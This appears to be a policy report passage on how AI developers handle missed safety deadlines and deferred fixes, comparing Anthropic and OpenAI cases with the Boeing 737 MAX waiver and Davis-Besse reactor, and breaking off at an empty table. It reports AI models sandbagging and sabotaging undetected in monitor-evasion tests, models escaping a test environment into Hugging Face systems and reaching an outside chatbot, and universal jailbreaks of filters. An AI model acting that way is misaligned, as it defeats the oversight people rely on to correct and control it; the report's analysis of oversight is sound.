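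Companies rarely admit openly that a safety test was late. In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that it had completed its latest evaluations three days after the three-month interval in its policy ended. It said staff had used the time to get better performance out of the model, and it judged the risk to be minimal. It then lengthened the interval to six months to avoid rushing the evaluations. Anthropic also acknowledged that some tests had left out basic techniques, such as letting the model make several attempts and counting the best one. These omissions are probably more important than the delay, because weak tests can lead a company to underestimate a danger, while three days are unlikely to matter much. The company said it had begun tracking these gaps systematically.

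Anthropic has since published a roadmap of its safety goals. On 2 April 2026 it reported that it had met two of them by launching a set of ambitious research projects and completing an internal study of how different data retention policies could improve its safeguards. It replaced the first goal with more detailed ones for the projects already under way. The roadmap resembles a register more than a one-off promise does, because readers can see which goals the company has completed and what has replaced them.

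### Ratings and findings still open in autumn 2026

In May 2026, OpenAI published a safety document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet California's legal requirements. It covers four kinds of risk: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control over AI systems. OpenAI committed to assigning each new model one of three risk tiers for each kind. The company released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full model in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. By 14 September, it had not published a tier for any of them, according to *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026).

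OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied with the law, and that its older Preparedness Framework remained the basis of its approach. It had rated the models under that framework and placed Astra at the highest level for cyberattacks. The Midas Project objected that the older framework has no rating for loss of control. It may not cover manipulation either, because OpenAI removed persuasion from it in April 2025.

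The Astra card reports at length on whether the model stays within its instructions and whether it can escape monitoring, both of which bear on loss of control. OpenAI had therefore run relevant tests, but it had not published a tier, its overall judgement of how serious that risk was. This is a significant omission for someone deciding whether the safeguards were adequate, though it would probably take much less work to correct than a missing set of tests.

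The Astra card also reports that the model's written reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's. In tests where OpenAI instructed it to evade the monitors, the model could deliberately underperform without detection and could sometimes carry out sabotage unnoticed. OpenAI stressed that these conditions were artificial and that Astra was generally less likely than the older model to break safety rules. It said it was continuing to investigate and, elsewhere in the card, that it planned to share more about its evaluations and monitoring "in the future". It gave no date for either, so there is no deadline for judging whether the follow-up is late.

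The publication date of a model card can be unclear. *Model Drop*, a newsletter post about the launch of Gemini 3.5 Flash, complained that Google had published no safety card for the model. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash Model Card* (2026) is dated only "May 2026", so Google may have published it after the launch, or the newsletter's writer may have missed it. The post also faulted Google for not giving ratings under the "Preparedness Framework", which is OpenAI's, so its claim that there was no card needs independent confirmation.

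### What outside trackers can and cannot see

The Midas Project tracks changes to companies' safety policies and breaches of them on a dashboard called Watchtower. It asked Google the questions about Deep Think and reported the missing tiers at OpenAI. It also challenged OpenAI over GPT-5.3-Codex in a dispute about safeguards, which Fortune (2026) covered in February. According to Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short*, an earlier report by the group graded companies on their Seoul promises and gave Anthropic the highest mark, a B−.

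Two other trackers compare the documents themselves. ConductAtlas automatically records edits to company policies and system cards, which makes it harder for a company to change a promise unnoticed. Its *Change record* (2026) shows, for example, that OpenAI edited its governance framework in late August and the card for its older GPT-5.5 model on 2 September. Free Systems' *Model Cards* compares 28 cards from nine developers and looks for gaps in their reporting. Twenty-one of the cards are for models dated April to September 2026, which suggests that publishing a card had become common practice, but models that never had a card would not appear in the collection.

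The broadest comparison is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which seven experts graded nine companies on evidence collected up to 3 June. Anthropic received the highest grade, a C+, and three companies failed. The grades measure the overall quality of safety practices, so a company could publish every report on time and still get a low grade. In an earlier comparison of eight developers, the institute recorded only four as having run their final safety tests on the released version. The other four may have done so without disclosing it.

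In the index, the Future of Life Institute also recommended that OpenAI assess the risks of internal use before it becomes widespread, because employees may use a model for weeks before customers can. In September, OpenAI reported that it now requires Astra-based models to pass alignment tests before internal use, followed by a period of restricted access. It attributed the tighter controls to a security incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and to Astra's ability to carry out cyberattacks. Outsiders would find it very difficult to check whether OpenAI follows these rules, because it does not normally announce when its staff start using a model.

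These trackers depend largely on what companies publish or tell reporters. They can show when a card came out, but usually not when the developer ran each test, which saved version it used, or whether it left out an unfavourable result. They also don't cover what a company has told a government in confidence. For Grok 4, the card's exact publication date is known, but whether xAI tested the model before releasing it still depends on the word of one adviser.

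## What happens when an AI developer misses its own deadline or safeguard

Outsiders rarely learn that an AI developer has missed an internal deadline unless the developer tells them. In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that it had exceeded its three-month interval between tests by three days. At the same time, it doubled the interval to six months. Developers write these rules themselves, so they also decide what a rule means, whether they have broken it and whether to keep it.

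### Anthropic's three-day delay

The late tests were one of four shortfalls that Anthropic found when it checked its own record.

| Shortfall | Response |
|---|---|
| Staff finished the tests three days late | Anthropic clarified how to count the interval and doubled it |
| Staff replaced the policy's placeholder tests of autonomy without updating the policy | Anthropic reworded the policy |
| Some tests left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model | Anthropic began tracking the gaps |
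| Tests in one area were not designed to show a sixfold margin below the danger threshold | Anthropic replaced the fixed margin with a more general requirement |

Three of the four responses changed the policy. Only the response to the weak tests changed what staff did, and Anthropic did not list the gaps, name anyone responsible or give a date for closing them.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) justifies the longer interval in its change log, which says that under the three-month schedule, teams had put frequent testing ahead of thorough testing and better methods. This is a good reason. Anthropic also disclosed the three-day delay voluntarily, and critics who treat such a delay as a scandal give companies a reason not to disclose the next one.

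Anthropic missed its limit by three days and then extended it by about 90. It could have kept the three-month schedule and allowed one two-week extension for a written reason, much as an airline may extend a repair deadline once. The longer interval also doubled how long a new danger could go unnoticed, unless growth in computing power triggered a test sooner. Whether that was worthwhile depends on how much better the later tests were, which nobody could know in October 2024. The procedure is easier to criticise than the new interval, because Anthropic missed the limit, judged the delay harmless and moved the limit without needing any outsider's agreement.

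### The promise to define the next safety level

Anthropic's early policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), each stricter than the last. The company promised to define each level's tests by the time it developed models at the level below. Keeping that promise would have stopped it from building a more dangerous model before deciding how to recognise one.

Anthropic dropped the promise on 31 March 2025. On 22 May it released Claude Opus 4, its first model with ASL-3 protections. The model was almost certainly in development by March, so the promise was already due or about to come due.

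Anthropic explained that dangerous capabilities do not naturally arrive in groups. For example, a model might approach the threshold for weapons without being close to the one for automating AI research. In the same update, the company added a threshold for helping state weapons programmes and split its AI research threshold into two, so it had done some of the work it had promised. But the replacement promise was only to reconsider the list of thresholds whenever the company upgraded its safeguards. It is much harder for outsiders to tell whether a company has reconsidered a list properly than to notice that a definition is missing.

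Eight days before releasing Opus 4, Anthropic also narrowed its ASL-3 security standard so that the standard no longer required protecting models against theft by sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that weapons misuse was more likely to come from many users getting past a model's safeguards than from a stolen copy. The argument is plausible, but Anthropic still accepted a weaker protection without recording an exception, as the shuttle manager did by lowering the required strength of the booster rings. Anthropic did publish the change and its reasons, so outsiders could object.

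### Anthropic's schedule since 2026

Anthropic rewrote the whole policy on 24 February 2026 and had revised it four more times by 8 July. Under the older version, Anthropic committed not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. Version 3 separates the company's own plans from stricter measures that it recommends to the whole industry but cannot promise to follow alone. Anthropic reasons that if a careful developer stops while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace of AI development.

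Anthropic still promises to delay its work in some circumstances, such as when it has a highly capable model, has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, and cannot make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This promise lapses if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. It may also choose to pause at any time. But an unfinished safeguard no longer halts work by default, so missing a requirement now has much weaker consequences.

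Version 3 does set deadlines for reporting. Anthropic must publish a Risk Report every three to six months, and each report covers the situation on a date up to 30 days before publication. If Anthropic publishes a report on 31 March covering its models on 1 March, a model released on 2 March might not appear in a Risk Report until 30 September, nearly seven months later. Anthropic introduced the 30-day allowance in July 2026 to make the reports more thorough. It made a similar trade-off between timeliness and thoroughness with its tests in 2024.

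Two further rules shorten this wait for the riskiest models:

- When Anthropic releases a model that it considers significantly more capable than any whose main risks it has publicly analysed, it must publish an analysis of that model.
- When only its staff use a model, it has 30 days to publish an analysis after determining that the model could pose significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated AI research.

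The 30 days begin when Anthropic makes its own determination, so a slow decision postpones the deadline. A slow evaluation does the same for cloud providers under FedRAMP's rules.

The goals in Anthropic's safety roadmap are looser. The company describes them as public goals on which it will grade itself, "not hard commitments". It says it will try not to make a goal less ambitious simply because it cannot achieve it. It also keeps old versions of the roadmap online, so readers can compare a revised goal with the original. Anthropic must discuss in its next Risk Report any goals it has missed, so a late report could delay that explanation too.

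The policy contains no grace period for a late Risk Report, no procedure for extending the deadline and no fixed consequence for missing it. Staff can report a breach anonymously, and can choose a recipient other than the officer who runs the policy. Anthropic must then investigate, correct any breach it confirms and record the findings. Its board hears about all such reports every quarter, and promptly if a confirmed breach involves a material safety risk, but the company decides whether to tell the public. About once a year, an outside reviewer checks whether Anthropic followed its main procedures, but does not judge whether its safety decisions were right. The reviewer should notice a missed deadline, though perhaps many months later.

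### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026, OpenAI and its critics disagreed about whether the company had missed a safeguard. On 5 February, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model and the first it treated as "High" risk for cyberattacks. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI does not deploy a model at that level until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risks.

OpenAI had safeguards against misuse by customers, including filters and identity checks. The dispute was about protection against the model itself while OpenAI's staff were using it. A model that is good at hacking might copy itself out of the company's systems or sabotage research if it had harmful goals. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that the Midas Project accused OpenAI of releasing the model without the protections its framework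 required against such behaviour.

OpenAI had anticipated the objection. In a note in its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the company said it had recently realised that its framework was "ambiguous" and could be read as requiring these safeguards for any internal use of a model with High cyber capability. OpenAI said it had meant to require them only if the model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It promised to clarify this in future versions of the framework but gave no date.

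Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, replied that the documents did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project argued that even if they were ambiguous, OpenAI should have clarified them before releasing GPT-5.3-Codex. It also doubted that the model lacked autonomy, because an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already scored highest in the world on tests of completing tasks alone.

Even on OpenAI's reading of its framework, the exemption depended on whether the model was capable of long-range autonomy, which the company could not measure well. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no robust tests for this ability and was relying on substitutes, such as a benchmark of command-line tasks. Its staff, including an internal safety advisory group, judged from these that the model lacked the ability, and OpenAI went ahead despite the gap in its evaluations.

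OpenAI had treated a similar uncertainty about hacking in the opposite way. It had no definitive evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex had High cyber capability either, but it applied the safeguards for that level because it could not rule that out. Under the same rule for autonomy, it would have needed the disputed safeguards. OpenAI did monitor its staff's standard use of Codex and had some reassurance from seeing little sign of misalignment. But this monitoring happened after the model had acted, so it could not stop those actions. OpenAI conceded that the monitoring was not adequate for the formal safeguards report its framework would have required.

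OpenAI also left some misuse findings open. Over 1,375 hours, outside testers found six complete universal jailbreaks, ways of getting past a filter that work on many different harmful requests. The company decided these were "not blocking and will be remediated", relying on its other safeguards and on the effort the attacks required. The UK AI Security Institute then built another universal jailbreak in about ten hours. With up to 200 attempts per request, it worked on 78% of a set of forbidden requests. The two exercises differed, but the institute's result suggests that a skilled attacker might need much less effort than the 1,375 hours imply. In effect, OpenAI granted itself a deferral with a stated reason and several compensating measures but no expiry date.

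### From the February dispute to the autumn rules

In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of a restricted test environment and into systems belonging to Hugging Face. An unreleased research model was mainly responsible, so the incident does not prove that GPT-5.3-Codex was unsafe in February. But it shows that the risk behind the disputed safeguards was real, and that within five months OpenAI had models capable of such a breach. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI was not monitoring the model that escaped. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said the company had underestimated what the model could do.

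In August, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, most of which dated from 2023. It also introduced monitoring designed to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying behaviour. The company made this monitoring compulsory for reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, on all models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. The monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power required, which helps explain why a developer might hesitate to apply such safeguards to a model it believes is not dangerous.

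The following month, OpenAI designated its Astra model as Critical for cyberattacks, the level above High. At the Critical level, the framework also requires safeguards during development, regardless of release plans. OpenAI therefore could not avoid safeguards for Astra's internal use by arguing that the model lacked autonomy, though it could still make that argument about a model rated High.

### OpenAI's release reviews and safety cases

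On 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out a fuller system that divides a model's life into research, internal use and release to customers. The Japanese news outlet 日本時事新聞 reports in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) that a model must pass a safety review before each move to the next stage. Reviewers assess both the model and its safeguards. If the evidence is not good enough, OpenAI may stop training or hold back a release.

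OpenAI had recently stopped work after a safeguard failed. On 20 September, a model in training exploited a fault in the internet address lookup system to send questions to an outside chatbot. 日本時事新聞 reports that monitors detected this within 15 minutes and that a person began checking three minutes later, but that the job ran for another two and a half hours. OpenAI then suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October, while it investigated and added two independent barriers.

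It also built a central system that stops a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. If that system fails, the models also stop. The default is to stop, as it is for airliners but was not for the shuttle.

The reviews seem less suited to smaller problems that remain when a model passes. 日本時事新聞 does not mention a list of these problems, deadlines for fixing them or a rule for missed deadlines, though OpenAI may keep a list internally. The 35-second delay would belong on such a list, because the company is working to reduce it to zero but has announced no date. If a review can only pass or fail a model, reviewers will be reluctant to block a release over a minor fault, so they need somewhere to record the fault when they pass the model.

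A safety case could partly fill this gap. It is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. If a developer had to set out the evidence for each claim, an unfinished test would show up as a claim without evidence. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argues that structured safety documents should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. But it calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star", and OpenAI was then still working on a framework to turn its guidelines into rules.

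The reviews also depend on who can refuse approval. The safety advisory group makes recommendations, which OpenAI's leaders can reject, subject to oversight by the board's safety committee. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign for stronger control by OpenAI's non-profit parent, cites court testimony from the committee's chair, Zico Kolter. He said the committee had twice formally requested a delay to a model. This is some evidence that the committee will intervene, although two requests do not show how often it should have intervened.

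### What the law adds

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, makes a large developer's published framework legally binding. The Midas Project could therefore accuse OpenAI of breaking the law over GPT-5.3-Codex, even though the law has no rule about long-range autonomy. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. The state attorney general's office told Nolan it could not confirm or deny any investigation.

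The developer still writes the framework and may change it, but the statute requires it to publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. Anthropic could therefore lawfully double a testing interval today, as it did in 2024, if it published the change and explained why. The law is stricter on a developer that keeps a rule but doesn't follow it, which is why the meaning of OpenAI's wording mattered so much.

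SB 53 also requires developers to publish a report on each new frontier model by the time they deploy it. A three-week delay like Google's with Gemini 2.5 Pro would now probably be unlawful, though a company might argue that an experimental release did not count as deployment. Every three months, or on "another reasonable schedule" that they choose, large developers must send the state a summary of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models.

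Incident reporting has firmer deadlines. In California, developers generally have 15 days to report an incident, or 24 hours if it creates an imminent risk of death or serious injury (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, 2026). New York's RAISE Act will allow 72 hours for critical safety incidents from January 2027 (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026). Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (*Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026). An auditor could discover a missed internal deadline that the company had not disclosed.

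The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is the only one of these measures that explicitly allows a late model report. Companies that sign it agree to give the EU's AI Office a safety report by the time they release a model. They may deliver the full report up to 15 working days late if they supply an interim version and the office accepts that they are acting in good faith. This is close to a well-designed deferral, because it has a fixed limit, a temporary substitute and an outside body that can refuse. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* says that OpenAI has committed under the EU rules to reconsider the reports on its most capable models at least every six months. It must also revise a report if further training changes what the model can do.

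| Rule | What is due | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy | Risk Report | Every 3 to 6 months |
| Anthropic's policy | Analysis of a riskier internal model | 30 days after the company identifies it |
| California's SB 53 | Report on a new model | By deployment |
| California's SB 53 | Report of an incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| New York's RAISE Act | Report of a critical incident | 72 hours |
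| Illinois's SB 315 | Independent audit | Every year from 2028 |
| EU code of practice | Report on a new model | By release, or up to 15 working days later with an interim report |

California can fine a developer up to $1 million for each violation, and New York up to $1 million for a first violation. The EU code is voluntary, but the AI Act behind it allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $10 billion in revenue, a violation could cost up to $1 million in California and $300 million in the EU. A $1 million fine would do little to deter such a company from releasing a model a few weeks early, although the company might care more about the publicity.

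In August 2026, OpenAI asked California to go beyond reporting and require developers to monitor new models during training and testing. Under such a rule, a developer could break the law by leaving a model unmonitored, as OpenAI had done before the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI had lobbied against SB 53 the year before. Darren Kimura, who runs an AI control company, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the new duties might be necessary but would also burden smaller competitors.

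Monitoring would still not set a deadline for repairs. The legal deadlines in the table apply to reports and audits, not to fixing the problems a developer's tests have found. OpenAI could leave the six jailbreaks in GPT-5.3-Codex unfixed indefinitely without missing any of these deadlines.

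## How expiry dates and registers are gamed or hollowed out

The new AI laws set no deadline for repairs, and adding one would not be enough by itself. Other industries have long had deadlines, and people have gotten around many of them, often unintentionally. The table sorts these cases by the part of the exception system that failed.

| Part that gave way | What happens | Earlier case |
|---|---|---|
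| The record | Nobody records the issue | Spanair crews logged only three of six episodes of overheating |
| The category | Someone gives the issue a milder label | Shuttle managers assigned an "action" for the foam loss of October 2002 instead of declaring an anomaly |
| The rule on extension | Renewal becomes routine | Mulloy waived the booster constraint for six flights in a row |
| The compensating measure | A temporary precaution replaces the requirement | Navy ships sailed on mitigation plans instead of certificates |
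| Closure | Someone closes the issue on paper | Thiokol asked in December 1985 to close O-ring problems it had not solved |
| The expiry date | Someone moves the deadline itself | Anthropic doubled its testing interval after missing it by three days |
| The approver's attention | So many items come up together that approval is automatic | Shuttle launch reviews had under five seconds for each waiver on a critical item |

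Some of these failures are visible in the register itself. Repeated extensions are obvious if it keeps the original date, and many sudden closures change the totals. But an unrecorded issue doesn't appear in the register at all, and a mislabelled one looks like any other minor item. Finding those takes separate evidence, such as the flight recorder that revealed the missing Spanair entries.

The O-ring problem alone went through four of these failures: assignment to a milder category, routine extension, a compensating measure in place of a repair, and closure on paper. Preventing one of these failures can make another more likely. If every extension needed an outsider's signature, managers would have more reason to close an item early or rate it as minor.

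It is hard to tell whether moving a deadline was justified, because the original date may have been wrong. Moving it also keeps the issue from appearing overdue on the register, as does restarting the time limit with each new version of a product. In 2022, the US Congress had to decide whether to move a deadline it had set.

### The Boeing 737 MAX certification deadline

Two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, in 2018 and 2019, killed 346 people. In both, faulty data from one sensor triggered software that played a critical part in the crash, and a series of warnings probably confused the pilots. In December 2020 Congress barred the FAA from certifying new airliners after 27 December 2022 unless they had a modern crew-alerting system. Title 49 of the U.S. Code defines this as a system that distinguishes between warnings, cautions and advisories, and helps pilots decide what to deal with first.

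Boeing was still seeking certification for two versions of the aircraft, the MAX 7 and MAX 10, which lacked such a system. According to Aviation Week's *New Federal Law Mandates Safety System Upgrades For 737 MAX*, few people in 2020 expected the rule to affect them, because it would not apply for two years. But the FAA was scrutinising new aircraft more closely after the crashes, and by late 2022 it had certified neither version.

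The agency told Godlewski, in *Boeing May Miss End-of-Year 737 Deadline*, that only Congress could extend the deadline. An act of Congress is much harder to get than the phone call or signature that many extensions require, but Boeing had leverage. The Daily World's *Boeing CEO ready to cancel 737 MAX 10 unless Congress acts* reports that its chief executive, Dave Calhoun, said he was ready to cancel the MAX 10, which then had about 640 orders. The alternative to cancelling, if Congress refused, was a costly redesign of the cockpit.

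AviationPros' *American Airlines Pilots Oppose Congressional Extension for Boeing, Demand Upgrade* describes a letter in which 800 relatives and friends of the crash victims accused Calhoun of "resorting to bullying Congress". The American Airlines pilots' union opposed an extension, while other aviation unions warned that keeping the deadline could lead to job losses, according to Claims Journal (2022).

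A week before the deadline, congressional leaders added a waiver to a government funding bill, which became law on 29 December, two days after the deadline. The waiver exempted every aircraft whose manufacturer had applied for certification before 27 December 2020, so the MAX 7 and MAX 10 never have to meet the alerting requirement.

In return, Boeing had to add two features to the whole MAX family: a synthetic angle-of-attack system, as a further check on the sensors involved in the crashes, and a way for pilots to silence stall and overspeed warnings. Newly built MAXs would need both features starting one year after the FAA certified the MAX 10, and all MAXs would need them to fly starting three years after that certification.

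Those periods depended on an event with no fixed date. In December 2022 Boeing thought the FAA might certify the MAX 10 in late 2023 or early 2024, which would have put the deadline for the whole fleet no later than early 2027. The FAA certified it on 20 October 2026 (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10*), so the deadline is now October 2029. The deadline moved back by more than two and a half years without a vote to extend it. Boeing had little reason to cause this delay, since it had 1,555 orders for the MAX 10 and could not deliver any until the FAA approved it. But passengers on older MAX aircraft have had to wait longer for the new features.

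Enforcing the original deadline would have hurt mainly Boeing, its workers and the airlines waiting for aircraft. Under the 2022 law, Boeing must pay for the two features, and airlines must have them installed or stop flying the aircraft. Passengers bear any remaining risk until the features are installed.

The waiver brought some gains for safety. Its conditions cover the MAX 8 and MAX 9 aircraft already in service, which the original rule did not. Senator Maria Cantwell, who proposed the conditions, called them "much stronger than the no-strings-attached approach" that others had first offered. The approaching deadline probably helped her win them, because Boeing needed the waiver from Congress. It is less clear that two added features make up for the missing alerting system.

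FAA's *Implementation of Required Safety Enhancements on Boeing 737 MAX Airplanes* (2025) commits the agency to monitoring Boeing's instructions to airlines and the work on American aircraft, but it sets no intermediate targets. If hundreds of aircraft are still waiting for the work in the summer of 2029, Congress will face the same choice as in 2022, this time with many airlines asking for relief instead of one manufacturer.

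### The delayed inspection at Davis-Besse

At the Davis-Besse nuclear power plant in Ohio, a steel cap six inches thick, called the vessel head, covers the reactor, and 69 nozzles pass through the cap. The cooling water contains boric acid, which helps control the nuclear reaction but can corrode the steel if it leaks.

In spring 2001, inspections at a plant in South Carolina found large cracks in several nozzles. That August the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) asked the operators of the most susceptible reactors to inspect their nozzles by 31 December or explain why it was safe to wait. Inspection required a shutdown, and Davis-Besse's operator, a subsidiary of FirstEnergy, wanted to wait until 31 March 2002, when it already planned to shut down to refuel.

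GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004) describes what followed. In September, NRC staff judged that the plant met only one of five safety principles, and later concluded that it probably met none. They drafted an order to shut it down. In late November the NRC told the company about the order and asked whether it could do anything to make the order unnecessary. The next day the company offered to lower the reactor's temperature from 605 to 598 °F, assign an operator to start emergency cooling if needed, and shut down by 16 February. This was 47 days after the proposed date, instead of the 90 the company had asked for. The NRC accepted within days.

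In March 2002, workers found a cavity the size of a pineapple in the reactor's vessel head. Acid had eaten through all six inches of steel, leaving only a thin stainless steel lining that was not designed to hold the pressure. The lining had bulged and showed signs of cracking. If it had burst, the reactor would have lost cooling water, and a meltdown would have been likely if the backup systems had also failed.

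Most of the damage developed before the 47-day extension, probably over several years. An industry study had put the highest rate of such corrosion at about four inches a year. At that rate, the extension would account for about half an inch (4 × 47/365 ≈ 0.5), but the lining could have burst on any of those days.

The NRC's inspector general criticised the extension, finding that the NRC had granted it largely to spare the company money and that the 31 December date had no scientific basis. Meserve (2003), the commission's chairman, rejected most of the criticism. He replied that the staff had unanimously found no significant safety concern, that the NRC had always allowed operators to justify a later date, and that the cracks were within the range the staff had predicted. He conceded that the staff should have documented their reasons sooner.

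Meserve has a point about the cracks, and it would be unfair to judge the staff as if they had known about the corrosion. But they had assessed only the hazard they knew about. GAO also found that their risk estimate was flawed and too low, yet still exceeded the level the NRC generally accepted. The agency had no specific guidance for deciding on a shutdown, so it used rules meant for changes to a plant's licence.

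GAO called the standard of proof a "Catch-22" because the NRC believed it needed direct proof of a leak to order a shutdown on that ground, but could get that proof only by shutting the plant down. Meserve denied that the agency required absolute proof, since the draft order rested on a possible hazard, not a confirmed leak. Still, the NRC had ordered only one operating plant to shut down in 28 years, after finding control room staff asleep. Requiring a plant to shut down unless its operator can prove that waiting is safe would avoid this problem.

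According to the Justice Department's *Firstenergy Nuclear Operating Company to Pay $28 Million* (2006), the company admitted that the government could prove its employees had knowingly made false statements to the NRC to win the delay. Several earlier failures had helped hide the corrosion. The NRC's *EA-05-071* (2005) found that the company had closed at least three reports of acid deposits without finding their source, and had recorded that it had cleaned and inspected the whole vessel head when it had not. Mainly because of the cost, the company had also spent more than a decade putting off a modification that would have made the head easier to inspect.

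In late 2001, an early shutdown would have cost FirstEnergy money immediately, while waiting put people living near the plant at risk. The company later paid most of the bill. Toledo Blade's *FirstEnergy to pay $28 million fine for lying* (2006) reports that FirstEnergy spent about $605 million on repairs, improvements and replacement power during the two-year shutdown. This was 18 times the $33.45 million it agreed to pay in the two penalties, and it could not legally pass those penalties on to customers. The NRC disciplined none of its own staff.

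### Laws that expire

Legislatures have tried expiry dates on a larger scale through sunset clauses, which end a law on a set date unless legislators renew it. Bar-Siman-Tov (2017), in *New Study Explores Relationship Between Temporary (Sunset) Legislation, Better Regulation*, found that most of the temporary laws studied in Israel had expired, although many people assume that legislators nearly always renew such laws. Temporary laws had risen from about 3% of all new laws in the first parliament to 15% in the nineteenth.

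However, a law can lapse without anyone having learned from it. Bar-Siman-Tov also found that Israeli practice did not fit the theory that temporary laws serve as experiments and lead to better regulation. Some of these laws may have dealt with a passing problem that nobody had reason to revisit. Safety exceptions are also harder to let expire than many temporary laws, because the equipment has to stop if the requirement is still unmet when the exception ends.

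Unread renewals are hard to count because the vote looks the same whether or not legislators studied the law. Experience in American states suggests that reviews become routine. In 1976 Colorado passed one of the first broad sunset laws, which would close government agencies unless legislators renewed them, and other states followed. By the 1990s enthusiasm had faded, and several states had repealed their laws or adopted milder audits. The Archbridge Institute's *The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws* suggests that the first reviews removed low-value programmes, and that agencies then learned how to survive later reviews.

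The evidence that review improves matters is weaker than the headline figure suggests. Using about 60 years of state data, the economist Ryan Quandt and Tanner Jones found that income per person was about 27% higher within ten years of a state adopting a sunset law, according to Quandt's summary for the institute. It is hard to believe that agency reviews could raise income that much. The estimate shrank considerably when the researchers excluded states without a good match for comparison, and some groups of states showed losses.

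Politics can also influence a review. Mercatus Center's *Sunset Clauses Lead to Political Power Plays, but Some Good Government* argues that state legislatures use sunset reviews mainly to keep agencies from growing too close to the governor, with some good government as a side effect. An executive could use safety reviews the same way, questioning a rival department's exceptions while renewing an ally's. WFD's *Sunset clauses and post-legislative scrutiny*, which concerns emergency laws, concludes that expiry dates protect the public only if they are well drafted and come with a substantive review.

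Quandt recommends requiring a positive vote for each renewal, banning automatic extensions and staggering the reviews. Staggering would give reviewers more time for each exception when the register is crowded. Suppose an organisation grants 120 exceptions at a product launch, all for 90 days. They all expire in the same week, so a reviewer who works 40 hours has 20 minutes for each. If the organisation spreads the expiry dates over 13 weeks, the reviewer has about nine exceptions a week and more than four hours for each.

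### Whether strict limits discourage recording

The main objection to strict limits is that they discourage people from logging problems. A mechanic who knows that logging a defect will ground an aircraft in ten days has a reason not to log it. The organisation then has a short register but knows less about its risks than it did under looser rules.

Davis-Besse provides some evidence for this. GAO reports that people there did not always log equipment problems, because whoever found a problem often had to fix it. The extra work deterred them, rather than a deadline, but a strict deadline would have strengthened the deterrent by making the work more urgent. The Navy's records are also consistent with the objection. They showed lapsed certificates accurately when a lapse did not keep a ship in port, and might have become less accurate if it had.

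Airlines record hundreds of deferrals despite strict limits, because they can legally fly with a listed fault only if someone has recorded it. An entry therefore gives the airline permission to fly for a few days as well as a deadline. The incentive to record a fault is weaker if it is not on the list, since recording it grounds the aircraft immediately.

A simple model shows what the replies to the objection have to achieve. Let L be the cost of logging a problem, p the chance that someone discovers a concealed one, and F the penalty for concealment. If a team conceals a problem and someone discovers it, the team still pays L and also pays F. Its expected cost is p(L + F), so logging is cheaper only if

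F > L(1 − p)/p

Suppose logging a problem causes ten days of delay. To deter people from hiding it, the penalty must be equivalent to more than 90 days of delay if the chance of discovery is 10%, but only more than ten days if the chance is 50%. If a stricter limit doubles the delay from logging to 20 days, the necessary penalty doubles too. Many people report problems out of conscience without making this calculation, but the model shows why a tighter deadline may need better detection or heavier penalties.

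Protected reporting reduces what workers stand to lose by speaking up. A formal programme is not enough, since Davis-Besse had one, yet GAO reports that a worker there received no respirator for a repair despite having raised concerns about inhaling boric acid residue. Managers could also make reporting less of a burden by giving the repair to someone other than the person who found the fault.

Outside detection raises p if the outsiders understand what they see. NRC inspectors based at the plant knew of acid deposits on the vessel head and air monitors clogged with acid, but they did not recognise what these meant. The NRC also inspected the plant less and asked fewer questions because it rated the operator a good performer. If regulators relax when they hear of few problems, lighter scrutiny gives a company a second reason not to record them.

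The third response is to punish concealment more heavily than lateness. At Davis-Besse the NRC did the opposite, fining the company $5 million for running the reactor with a leak but only $110,000 for false records and $120,000 for misleading answers. Under its policy, the NRC would have doubled the two smaller fines because the company had neither found the violations itself nor corrected them promptly, but a legal cap on daily penalties prevented this. A $28 million settlement for the false statements came only after a criminal investigation, four years after the damage was found.

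Heavy penalties can also frighten the people closest to a problem. Prosecutors charged a former engineer who had been in charge of inspecting the vessel head. He said managers had ignored his demands for more maintenance in 2000, and two watchdog groups accused the NRC of helping the company make him a scapegoat. Whether or not those claims are true, engineers who expect to be blamed for a fault will be less willing to record it. Fining the organisation for concealment, while protecting anyone who reports a problem promptly, would reduce this risk.

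### Which safeguards have evidence behind them

| Safeguard | Evidence | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
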